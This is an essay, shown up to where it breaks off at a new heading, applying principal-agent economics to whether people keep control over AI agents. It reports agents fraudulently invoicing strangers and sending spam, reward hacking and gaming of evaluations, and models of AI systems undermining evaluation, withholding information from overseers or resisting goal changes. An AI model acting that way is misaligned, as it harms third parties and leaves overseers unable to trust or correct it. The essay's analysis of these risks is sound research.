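# Whether People Still Control Outcomes When AI Agents Act for Them

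## What it means to control an outcome through someone else

Delegated control is the control that a person, a firm or a state keeps over an outcome while someone else acts. Shipowners have had varying amounts of it over captains, and governments over officials. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose it to machines even if no machine broke down. He imagined people using "a mechanical agency" whose work is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". The outcome would then depend on the purpose they gave the machine at the start, because they could not correct it later.

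Wiener argued against the common reassurance that a machine must stay subject to the people who made it, since nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. His counterexample was the checkers programs of his day, which could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He granted that people could probably work out eventually why a machine did what it did. But an explanation that arrives after the game is too late to help the player. This leaves open whether someone who can neither follow what a machine does on her behalf nor call it back still controls the result and, if not, when she lost control.

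In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies to software the terms economists and lawyers use when one party acts for another. The agent is whoever or whatever acts, and the principal is the person or body it acts for. The mandate is the task and powers the principal gives the agent, including their limits. Economists use "agency cost" for what the principal loses because the agent chooses differently than the principal would. Lawyers define the relationship more narrowly, by mutual consent and the principal's control. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, whether or not the law would count it as an agent. Usually one party, the developer, builds the system and another, the deployer, uses it for its own purposes. The deployer is normally the principal, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) also assume in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*.

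Kolt compares earlier language models to copilots, which produce text on request, and AI agents to autopilots, which take a goal, draw up a plan and act on it with little supervision. At the end of 2026, agents are strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Their employer, the evaluator METR, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. The length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR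 had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

People nevertheless give AI agents real powers. Andon Labs leased a Stockholm café and gave an AI agent, Mona, a budget and full operational authority over it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). For its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs let three leading models think up and run fifteen businesses with real money. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents, with no human help allowed.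 All fifteen lost money, and together they made twelve sales. GPT-6 Astra had finished with about $15,500 on average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of running a vending-machine business for a year, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ran five of the real businesses and sold nothing. An agent can evidently be given a manager's powers well before it has a manager's judgment, and the question of control arises as soon as it has those powers.

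### Four claims in one word

"She controls what her firm does" can mean that she caused the outcome, that she had the right to decide it, that she was able to change it, or that she must answer for it. These usually go together, so people use one word for all four, but any one can be true without the others.

A person can cause an outcome without controlling it. For example, a merchant might book space on a ship to send timber from Riga to Hull, and the ship might hit a fishing boat on the way. If the ship would have stayed in port without his booking, he helped cause the collision. But he had no right to set the ship's course and no way to change it, and nobody will ask him to account for the collision.

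To see the right to decide on its own, imagine a woman who inherits a ship the day after pirates have seized it. She has the legal right to decide where it sails next. But she did not cause the voyage the pirates are now making, she cannot change it, and she doesn't owe anyone an explanation of it.

A person can also have the ability to change an outcome and no other connection to it. A technician at a data centre could cut the power to the server that runs a stranger's pricing system. That would change tomorrow's prices, but the technician has not set any of them, has no right to change them and is not responsible for them as long as he leaves the power on.

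A new harbour director may take office a week after an oil spill. The town council can call her in to account for the spill, although she had no part in it, had no authority over the harbour at the time and cannot undo it now.

With AI agents, the last two claims are the easiest to confuse. Baum and colleagues describe the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable on its own, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group did not foresee this, and she had given up control over individual replies, which was the point of having the secretary. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the students an answer, because she had the chance beforehand to take precautions against that kind of harm. They call this strict moral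 answerability, a duty to explain and justify that holds even without fault. This is a reasonable view of what she owes, but it is not evidence that she was in control. Baum and colleagues designed it to hold even when someone lacks control over the particular act, so a regulator who finds someone answerable has not necessarily found someone who could have stopped the harm.

A person can also have the right to decide an outcome without the ability to change it. Wiener supposed that the clever Greek slave of a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes, even though the Roman had all the rights in the household. Of the four claims, the ability to change the outcome comes nearest to what people mean by control. The technician's case shows that this ability is not quite enough, since he can stop the prices but can't set them to what he wants.

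### The owner of a shipping firm

Suppose the owner of a shipping firm puts an AI system in charge of the firm's pricing, contracts and payments. Her one-sentence mandate is to keep the ships full and the firm profitable, within the law. She is the principal, her firm is the deployer, and the developer is a foreign company that has never heard of her.

In an easy case, a business owner sees every quotation, contract and payment as her AI system sends it out, understands why the system chose it, and can cancel it later at no cost. She has about as much control as she would with an excellent and very frank human manager.

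In another version of the case, she loses only what she can see. The system sends her a monthly profit figure and nothing else. She could understand and cancel any contract she asked for, but she does not know which one to ask for. Wiener compared this condition to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Wiener thought this could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could halt production on any day, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

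Suppose instead that she sees every quotation and can cancel any of them, but doesn't understand the reasons behind them. The system offers the timber merchant in Riga a rate below cost. This might be a mistake, or it might be the first step in a plan to win his grain traffic in the autumn. She can't tell which, so she would be guessing whether to cancel it. As with the secretary's refusals, the problem may also lie in the pattern, even if no single quotation looks odd. She could approve ten thousand sensible contracts that together leave the firm dependent on one customer.

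In the last case, she can see and understand everything but undo nothing, because contracts bind on signature and payments are final. She watches the system pay a deposit to a shipyard she knows is about to fail. She knows exactly why the system is paying, but she cannot get the money back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, classes executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible tasks, and drafting the same email as reversible. One piece of delegated work can contain both kinds. In the experiment reported in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and the directive to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. It could also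 shut down the email accounts, but it could not recall the 2,797 spam messages that the agents had sent.

Tomašev and colleagues list monitoring, verifiability and reversibility as separate features of a delegated task, and these match the owner's three losses fairly well. The loosest match is between verifiability and understanding, because she can verify that the year ended in profit without knowing why.

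Speed cuts across all of this. For any single act, the owner can step in only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to cancel < time until the act is final.

If she needs an hour to notice a problem, a day to judge it and a minute to cancel, she can't stop a payment that clears in a second, but she can stop a charter that can be cancelled until March. A faster system leaves less time before an action becomes final, without reducing the time she needs to stop it. Wiener's example was a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees and stop, even though his brakes work.

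### Steering, or only starting

Suppose the owner can see, understand and undo much less of what the firm does than she once could, but the firm is doing well. Does she still control it?

Many people would say yes, because she chose the system and set its purpose, and the prices depend on what she wants. Baum and colleagues draw on work about "meaningful human control" that makes this idea precise. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. If the owner came to care more about long-standing customers than about margins, and told the system so, the quotations would change. The outcome therefore depends on her will, even if she never reads a contract. Nobody expects principals with human staff to read every contract either. In the management theory that Baum and colleagues cite, a manager sets goals and limits beforehand, judges the results afterwards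 and stays out of the work in between. An eighteenth-century shipowner might wait a year for a letter from a captain in Canton, but it would be odd to say that he had no control over his trade.

The opposite answer is that she has started a process and now lives with its results. Someone who lights a fuse causes the explosion, and may have wanted it, but does not control it. On this view the owner made only the decision to install the system, and the system has made the rest. Kolt's example shows how much a mandate can leave undecided. A user tells an agent to "make $1 million" on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it may pass work to other agents. The agent decides whatever the user leaves open by acting. Andon Labs asked its models for profitable businesses,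 and one of the fifteen it got was a same-day printer of funeral programmes, which nobody at Andon Labs had chosen and which lost $503.

However, the comparison with the fuse sets too strict a standard for control. By that standard, anyone who hires a captain has given up control of the ship, and hardly anybody has ever controlled anything they couldn't operate alone. The pricing system also differs from a fuse because it may still respond to a new instruction, while a fuse burns the same way even if its owner changes their mind.

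Baum and colleagues take up a problem with tracking that the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised, which is that some reasons apply to anyone. A system that pursued whatever was best for the firm might quote the same prices under any owner, so its good conduct would not show that this owner was steering it. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons belong to the principal's own roles, as a supervisor's duty to her students belongs to her and not to people in general. This may settle whose reasons they are, but it does not show what the system would do if the principal wanted something it was not already disposed to do.

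The disagreement is sharpest when the systems do what their owners want. Suppose two firms' systems sign the same contracts and make the same payments for a year, all to their owners' liking. The first system would have changed course if its owner had objected, and the second would have carried on regardless. If control means having chosen a system that serves one's ends, both owners were in control all year. But under the tracking test, which began as a defence of that position, the second owner was not in control, because her system did what she wanted only by luck.

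## Steering an unobserved agent by rewards and results

After a year of identical contracts and payments, neither of those two owners could tell from the results which kind of system she had. Economists have studied this difficulty since about 1970 as the principal-agent problem. The principal sees the results but not what the agent did, and she tries to influence the agent's actions by tying rewards to the results.

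*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restraining the agent, including through budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, such as a deposit that a captain forfeits if cargo goes missing. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her, even after both have spent a sensible amount on monitoring and bonding.

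In their view, nobody can generally reduce the total to zero. A shipowner could put an inspector on every vessel, but the inspectors might cost more than the captains steal, so a sensible principal tolerates some misconduct.

### A cargo for the voyage home

Suppose a shipowner hires a broker in Riga to find cargo for a ship's return voyage. A full hold is worth 100 to her and an empty one is worth nothing. If the broker works hard, the chance of a full hold is 0.8. If he makes little effort, it is still 0.5, because cargo sometimes turns up by itself. He dislikes hard work as much as losing 6 in the same units, and the owner can't see whether he has done it. He doesn't mind risk, but he has no savings, so if he fails, she can withhold his pay but can't fine him.

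If she could watch him, she would pay him 6 for working and keep 80 − 6 = 74. Since she can't, a flat wage is useless, because he would take it and go home. She has to offer a bonus b for a full hold that makes working the better choice for him:

0.8b − 6 ≥ 0.5b, so b ≥ 20.

With a bonus of 20, the broker works. He expects 16 in pay, which leaves him a surplus of 10 after the cost of his effort. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. The owner nets 0.8 × (100 − 20) = 64, compared with 50 if she offers no bonus and he idles. The bonus gets him to work without her seeing whether he does, but it costs her 10 more than she would have to pay if she could see.

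Suppose the harbour gets busier, so that a cargo turns up without any effort 7 times in 10. Hard work now adds only 0.1 to the chance of success, so the bonus must satisfy 0.1b ≥ 6, which means at least 60. The owner would net 0.8 × 40 = 32 with the bonus and 70 without it, so she stops steering him. His work would still have been worthwhile, because it adds 10 to the expected value of the voyage and costs 6. The lost net gain of 4 is a residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

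Her profit has risen from 64 to 70, although she no longer has any influence over how hard the broker works. So good results are weak evidence that a principal has control, even when she chose the agent and wrote his contract.

In general,

smallest bonus = cost of effort ÷ (chance of success with effort − chance without).

When the result hardly depends on the broker's effort, the denominator is small and the bonus is very large. With the other numbers unchanged, the bonus is worth paying only while the chance of a good result without effort is below about 0.58, although effort is worth its cost until that chance reaches 0.74. Between these two figures, the owner would like the broker to work and he would do it for fair pay, but the bonus needed to make sure he does would cost her more than she would gain from it.

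The rent exists because the broker cannot pay the owner when the voyage fails. Holmström (2016) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a principal can get the ideal result from a risk-neutral agent by leasing him the business. The broker would pay the owner 74 in advance and keep whatever the voyage brought in. He would work because all the gains were his, and he would break even on average. The owner would get the same amount as if she could watch him. A broker with no savings can't make that payment. Competition between brokers doesn't remove the rent. If a rival offered to do the job for a bonus of 15, he would earn 6 by working and 7.5 by idling, so the owner would be unwise to hire him.

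The calculation also requires a lot of knowledge. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) finds that the principal's return may drop sharply when an agent's choices fall slightly short of the best one for him. At a bonus of exactly 20, the broker gains nothing by working instead of idling. If he misjudges slightly and idles, the owner nets 0.5 × 80 = 40, less than she would have had with no bonus at all. She can prevent this at little cost by offering 21. It is harder to guard against an agent whose model of the world differs from the principal's, the subject of *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026). If the broker believes that hard work raises the chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, he will want a bonus of 60 to work hard, whatever the true figures are. The paper proposes that the principal start with a list of models the agent might be using and learn from his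 behaviour which one it is. This works only if the right model, or one close to it, is on her list.

### Which signals to pay for

Control without observation thus depends on how much the results reveal about the actions. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) showed that using an additional signal in the contract can make both principal and agent better off, even if the signal is imperfect, as long as it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not. According to Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a standard textbook lists this "informativeness principle" among the very few general results in the field.

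Under Holmström's optimal contract, pay rises with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the agent worked divided by its probability if he didn't. For a full hold, the ratio is 1.6 in the quiet harbour (0.8 divided by 0.5) and only 1.14 in the busy one. The owner pays as if she were judging from the hold whether the broker worked. This is odd, because in the model she already knows that he works, having designed the contract to make him.

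Suppose the owner in the busy harbour can also see the broker's telephone bill. The bill is long with probability 0.9 if he works and 0.3 if he idles, whatever happens to the cargo. She pays a bonus only when the hold is full and the bill is long. The probability of both is 0.72 if he works and 0.21 if he idles, a difference of 0.51, so the bonus has to be 6 ÷ 0.51, or about 11.8. She expects to pay 8.5 and nets 71.5. That is slightly more than the 70 she gets by leaving him alone, so a fairly unreliable record is enough to make the bonus worth paying again.

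Some information has no such value. In Holmström's example, a householder's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not how much a burglar takes once inside. The insurer should therefore make the householder bear a fixed amount of any loss, whatever its size. But a signal can be useful even if the agent has no influence over it. If every other broker in Riga filled his ships that week, a full hold is weak evidence of this broker's effort, and the owner should take the other brokers' results into account.

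Because nobody objected, the results on every day of the year were equally likely under either of the two pricing systems in the shipping example (a likelihood ratio of 1). No payment based on those results could therefore favour the system that would have obeyed an objection over the one that would have ignored it.

Holmström's agents also dislike risk, which adds a cost that the broker's case leaves out, since pay that depends on luck is worth less to them. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent gets a fixed wage plus a share α of the output, and the best share is

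α = 1 ÷ (1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk, σ² the noise in the measurement, and c″ how steeply the cost of further effort rises. If rσ²c″ is 1, the agent should get half of the output. If the variance of the noise doubles, he should get a third, and he will work less. In a numerical example in the 1979 paper, a machine repairman whose care nobody can observe puts in half the effort that he would under observation, even with the best contract available.

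Once the telephone bill affects his pay, the broker can also run it up by making needless calls. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed agents who divide their time between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened their targets until some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was far greater. If an important task can't be measured at all and competes directly with a measurable one for the agent's time, the principal in the model does best to offer no incentive for either. The principal then has to rely on what the agent is inclined to do anyway.

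### Training in place of pay

An AI agent is not paid and has no leisure time to protect, so incentives designed for people may not apply to it. Kolt warns that building AI agents to pursue their own financial interests would create the conflict of interest that pay schemes are meant to resolve. But an agent can go wrong without being lazy or greedy. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives two reasons why a system that does its best may still do something unexpected. First, people find it hard to convey their goals completely, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2019 by comparing objectives to incomplete contracts. Second, a system takes on goals from several sources, and some of them contradict each other.

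Training shapes an AI system's behaviour as pay shapes the broker's. The developer scores the system's output and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The informativeness principle applies directly, because training cannot favour careful work over other behaviour that earns the same score.

However, the broker works for a future bonus, while the shipowner's pricing system acts on dispositions it acquired before she bought it. Unless somebody trains it further, this year's profits do not reward it. The foreign developer chose the scores used to train it, for purposes other than hers, and she has never seen them. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers who shape an agent's objective without the user's knowledge. The user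 may believe that she alone controls the agent.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory to training. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has many dimensions, the developer's evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has a limited amount of computation to spread over them all. The evaluation drives its behaviour with weight λ, and the principal's real priorities, so far as training has instilled them, drive it with weight 1 − λ. If the principal values a dimension at w and the evaluation rewards it at r, the system treats it as worth

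λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

Wang and Huang prove that if λ is above zero and the system puts some effort into every dimension, it puts less effort into each uncovered dimension than the principal would want.

For example, suppose the pricing system can put effort into this month's margin, which the evaluation covers, and into customers' goodwill, which it misses. The owner values the two equally, the evaluation rewards margin at the rate she values it, λ is one half, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The system then puts a fifth of its effort into goodwill, when half would be best for the owner. Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, but their proof shows only its direction, not its size. In this example, the owner loses only about 5% of the value she could have had.

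Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If a fixed fraction of the pairs matters and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero. They argue that scoring only the final outcome would not solve this, because a single score can guide the system in only one direction and leaves every other dimension uncontrolled. But the principal's interest is itself a single number in their model, so a score that measured it accurately would be enough, just as profit is enough for a broker who rents the business. In practice, nobody has an accurate score for goodwill, or for a lawsuit five years away.

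*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) directly tested whether language models respond to payoffs. In its text game, an agent can either answer its own question for 0.35 points or give that up and pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent's decision. Uncovering the hazard earns the team a reward, and the agent that uncovered it gets a share. From the fee and the share, Malenfant could calculate exactly when uncovering the hazard is no longer worthwhile for the agent, although the team would still gain. Each model made 3,015 decisions with a scripted partner.

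GPT-5.6 Sol followed the calculation almost perfectly. It never uncovered the hazard when doing so meant a small loss and always did when it meant a small gain. Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as exact. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the predicted point, but over the whole range it uncovered the hazard in 46.3% of the cases where doing so meant a loss. Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of those cases. Both of these models understood the payoffs, as they answered questions about them correctly every time. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

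A principal who relied on rewards would have steered Sol precisely and Fable hardly at all. She might have been pleased with Fable's conduct, but her rewards would not have caused it. She also could not have counted on Fable to act the same way in other settings. In a version of the game without the scripted partner, Fable uncovered the hazard in 55.6% of episodes when doing so was free and in 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, although the team would still have done better if both agents had paid.

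In the same game, an automatic procedure rewrote the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which the model paid to uncover a hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Malenfant had designed the game so that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between attractiveness and danger, and to zero when the least attractive option became the dangerous one. Someone who saw only the team's original score would have thought that the agents had learned to check for hazards.

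A firm that deploys a system without training it has few ways left to steer it. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two of them in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. Incentives offered in words had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Since success cannot exceed 100%, the extra expense is worthwhile only where the models would otherwise succeed less than about 21% of the time. It is also a stretch to call these resources an incentive, because they help the models succeed without changing what they try to do. Su's larger proposal is to make an agent's future resources depend on its verified record, much as a firm promotes and demotes its staff. In a simulation, this cut the rate at which agents gamed their measures from 33.3% to 11.5%.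 But Su had written the agents' response to incentives into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how real models would respond.

The theory needs no such adjustment when the agent is the company selling the AI service, because the company wants money and a court can hold both sides to the contract. A customer usually can't see which model the company ran, and the company saves money by running a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers payment by results combined with an option to inspect. If inspection is affordable and reveals which model the company used, the hidden-action problem disappears and the company's surplus falls towards zero. In the paper's experiments, the most capable and expensive model, GPT-4o, became the customer's best choice only when she could inspect.

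### Agents more capable than their principals

Since 2019, there has been a dispute over whether the theory applies to AI systems far more capable than the people they serve. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which machine learning gets ever better at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as reported profits or fewer complaints to the police. In this scenario, these measures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Some systems also come to seek influence for its own sake, and eventually people can no longer correct the course of events.

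The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took this as a claim about agency rents: AI agents would become so capable, and extract so much, that people would end up worse off than if they had never used them. He replied that nothing in the very large literature on agency supports this. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more of what the agent knows and does is hidden, when results are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily, but not that they get worse when agents are smarter. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who are in that sense already infinitely smart, and the rents are still modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler ministers, and suspected the opposite. He put the burden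 of argument on those who think AI is different.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he had meant this. He said he had not. He thought ordinary agency rents were enough, because they make AI systems as a group richer, and people then share the world with a new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still lose part of their share of influence over the future, which matters to them as well as their wealth. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the theory and the scenario are compatible. Models of agency rents cover how large a rent the agent gets, but not the harm he might later do with it, such as buying a gun and shooting the principal.

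This answers Hanson's objection for Christiano's scenario, but only by locating the danger outside the agency relationship, where the theory can't help us judge it. Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, in which a system pursues its assigned task by some catastrophic means that nobody had thought of. The loss there does occur within the agency relationship, but they say Hanson's argument still fails, because almost every model assumes that the principal knows all the actions open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, explained that it is easy to write a model in which the principal lacks this knowledge and ends up rewarding the agent for something disastrous. Few economists have bothered, because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only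 two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson was not persuaded and replied that people could call any theory brittle and limited. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to fill the gap if existing models missed much by ignoring this. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, and gave supply and demand as an example.

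The broker's case helps to decide between them. He is perfectly rational, but more intelligence would not help him because his only options are working and idling, and the owner knows both. Suppose a cleverer broker finds that he can forge the papers for a full hold. This costs him 1 in trouble and deceives the owner 95 times in 100. At a bonus of 20 he expects 18 from forgery and 10 from honest work. At a bonus of 60 he expects 56 from forgery and 42 from honest work, so a higher bonus makes forgery more tempting. Hanson's infinitely smart agent always picks the best of the options that the principal also knows about, whereas people who worry about very capable AI are worried about options she doesn't know about. Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument on this point, though it leaves them with no estimate of how likely such options are, and the theory is not evidence either way.

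The assumption that contracts can be enforced may not hold either. Jensen and Meckling noted that the contracts they studied depend on courts and, ultimately, the police. Nobody can sue an AI system for breach of contract and collect damages from it. One reader of Carlier and Davidson's essay thought this unimportant, because people delegate to software by setting its motivations, which need no court to enforce them. But developers can't write motivations down directly. They produce them by scoring behaviour, and Malenfant's rewritten instructions show that scoring can let unwanted behaviour through. Technical limits can replace some of what courts do. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats an agent's access to tools, communication channels and computing power as terms that the principal can enforce through technology.

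Carlier and Davidson expected that if contracts with AI systems proved unenforceable, people would soon notice and stop using them. Another reader objected that this assumes people get a chance to learn from their mistakes. People might also notice and carry on because the losses were small and the benefits large. The owner in the busy harbour makes this kind of choice when she stops paying for effort and takes her 70.

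Wang and Huang have since tried to model the missing case. They suppose that an agent can use some of its capacity to make its work harder to evaluate. A weak agent gains more by using that capacity for real work, but each further unit of work brings a smaller return. They conjecture that above some level of capability the agent gains more by undermining the evaluation, and that over some range above that level a more capable agent gives the principal worse results. They give a partial argument and say they have not proved it. If they are right, Hanson's young monarch could get worse results by appointing an abler minister, even if the new minister wanted exactly the same things as the last one.

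## Formal authority and real authority

A young monarch with able ministers would have them bring her proposals, which she would sign or refuse. Many firms use AI systems in the same way, with the system recommending and a person approving. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of such arrangements that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal can keep all her formal authority and still lose most of her real authority, because real authority depends on who has the information.

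### Who settles the decision

Suppose the shipowner and her AI system have to choose a project for one of her ships. The candidates all look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The owner has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the system has probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. Whoever fails learns nothing.

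If the owner knows the facts, she picks her favourite project, whatever the system proposes. If only the system knows them, it proposes its own favourite and she approves. Refusing would earn her nothing, and the system's favourite is worth something to her on average. If neither of them knows, the ship stays in port. The shares of decisions are therefore

settled by the owner: E

settled by the system: (1 − E)e

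no project: (1 − E)(1 − e).

With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the owner settles 10% of the decisions and the system settles 81%, even though she has the right to overrule it every time. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of uninformed approval rubber-stamping, and say the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

What this costs her depends on how far the two agree. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the system's favourite is worth αB to her on average. Likewise, the system's favourite is worth b to the system, and hers is worth βb to it. Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters. Both lie between 0 and 1, and 1 means full agreement. The payoffs are

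owner: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of her effort

system: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of its effort.

If B is 100 and α is 0.8, the owner gets 10 from the decisions she settles and 64.8 from those the system settles, for a total of 74.8 before accounting for her effort. If she never investigated and the system carried on as before, she would get 72. Investigating adds only 2.8, so it may be sensible for her to spend the time on something else.

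Her signature can still be useful despite her ignorance. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which one of the projects an agent might propose would lose money for the principal. If the agent's information is "hard", meaning that she can check it without effort once she sees it, she can refuse to sign until the agent shows that its proposal is not the losing one. She still won't know whether it is her favourite. She can't check "soft" information, so she can treat it only as a suggestion. If she expected the system's proposals to lose her money on average, she would refuse everything she didn't understand, and the system would have no real authority.

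Urgency can make it better for her to approve a proposal without looking, even when she could learn the facts. Suppose a charter would earn money every day until the season ends, α is again 0.8, and she can start investigating only once the system has proposed it. If she needs two days on average to learn the facts, Aghion and Tirole's condition implies (leaving interest aside) that she should approve without looking unless the charter has more than eight days to run. With less time, she would expect to lose more profit by waiting than she would gain by finding something better. They also point out that an agent may have a reason to submit a proposal late if the principal would dislike it.

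### Why a principal might stay uninformed

The owner should investigate up to the point where

(1 − αe)B = the cost to her of a little more effort.

The left side is 28 in the example. It would fall to about 6 if e rose to 0.99 and α to 0.95. As the system gets better and its aims get closer to hers, she has less reason to look, so real authority passes to it.

Real authority also passes to the agents when she takes on more of them. In the model, the burden of her effort depends on the total attention she gives them all. If she could learn the facts about half of one system's decisions, she could do so for only about 5% of each system's decisions if she had ten. With e at 0.9, the share of its decisions that each system effectively controls would rise from 45% to about 86%. The true shift is larger, because agents investigate more when they expect less interference, which gives her still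 less reason to look.

The agent's extra effort is also why the owner might gain from knowing less. For simplicity, suppose the agent's chance of learning the facts is always e = 1 − E. If the owner knows the facts half the time (E = 0.5), so does the agent, and the owner gets 70. If she knows them a tenth of the time, she gets 74.8, and if she never knows them, she gets 80. To get more than 80, she would have to know the facts more than three-quarters of the time, even if investigating cost her nothing.

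However, the agent has to believe that the principal won't look. Aghion and Tirole remark in a footnote that she would benefit from committing to play golf instead, but nobody would believe her because she would still gain by looking. Having too many subordinates is more convincing. In their model, the best-run firm always has more subordinates than would be profitable if adding them didn't change how they behaved.

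This differs from the case of the Riga broker, where both sides knew in advance that idling was wrong and the owner gained from any evidence of it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows at the start which project is right, and a principal who checks more discourages the agent from finding out. The two kinds of control still interact. If the owner pays an agent more for profitable projects, the agent looks harder for them and the owner has less reason to check, so the agent's real authority grows. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain how General Electric's head office managed its businesses in the 1980s. It ran the mature ones through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where rewards were harder to design.

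Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the model to AI systems that can act strategically, for instance by resisting changes to their goals. They called this part of their analysis speculative. Earlier work had assumed that a system would predict human intervention from people's past behavior. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that the system's beliefs about what people know would also matter, so designers may have to balance the information people need for meaningful oversight against its effect on the system's performance. They also reinterpreted the off-switch game, which models whether a robot would let a person turn it off, as a model of whether the robot would tell her what she needs to know to use the switch.

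The argument for staying ignorant applies poorly to the shipowner's system, which doesn't reduce its effort when she overrules it. If e stays at 0.9 whatever she does, she gets 72 when she never knows the facts and 86 when she knows them half the time, so her only reason to check the facts less often is the value of her time.

The model's account of secrecy seems more relevant. Suppose the system can tell the owner something at the start that makes her own investigation easier. If this raises E, the system's payoff changes by (β − e)b per unit. The system therefore gains from informing her only if β, which measures how well her favourite project suits it, is greater than e, its chance of finding its own. With β at 0.8 and e at 0.9, it would do better to withhold the information. As e approaches 1, this becomes true of any system whose aims differ from hers even slightly. In the basic model,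 an agent with formal authority has no such reason for secrecy, since the owner can't overrule it and may know something useful when it hasn't found a project itself.

None of this shows that an actual AI system would keep secrets. To do so, it would need to have preferences about the outcome and act on them strategically. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe one way this could happen, in which a robot expects a person to rewrite its reward function and withholds information to preserve the current one.

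### How much one person can supervise

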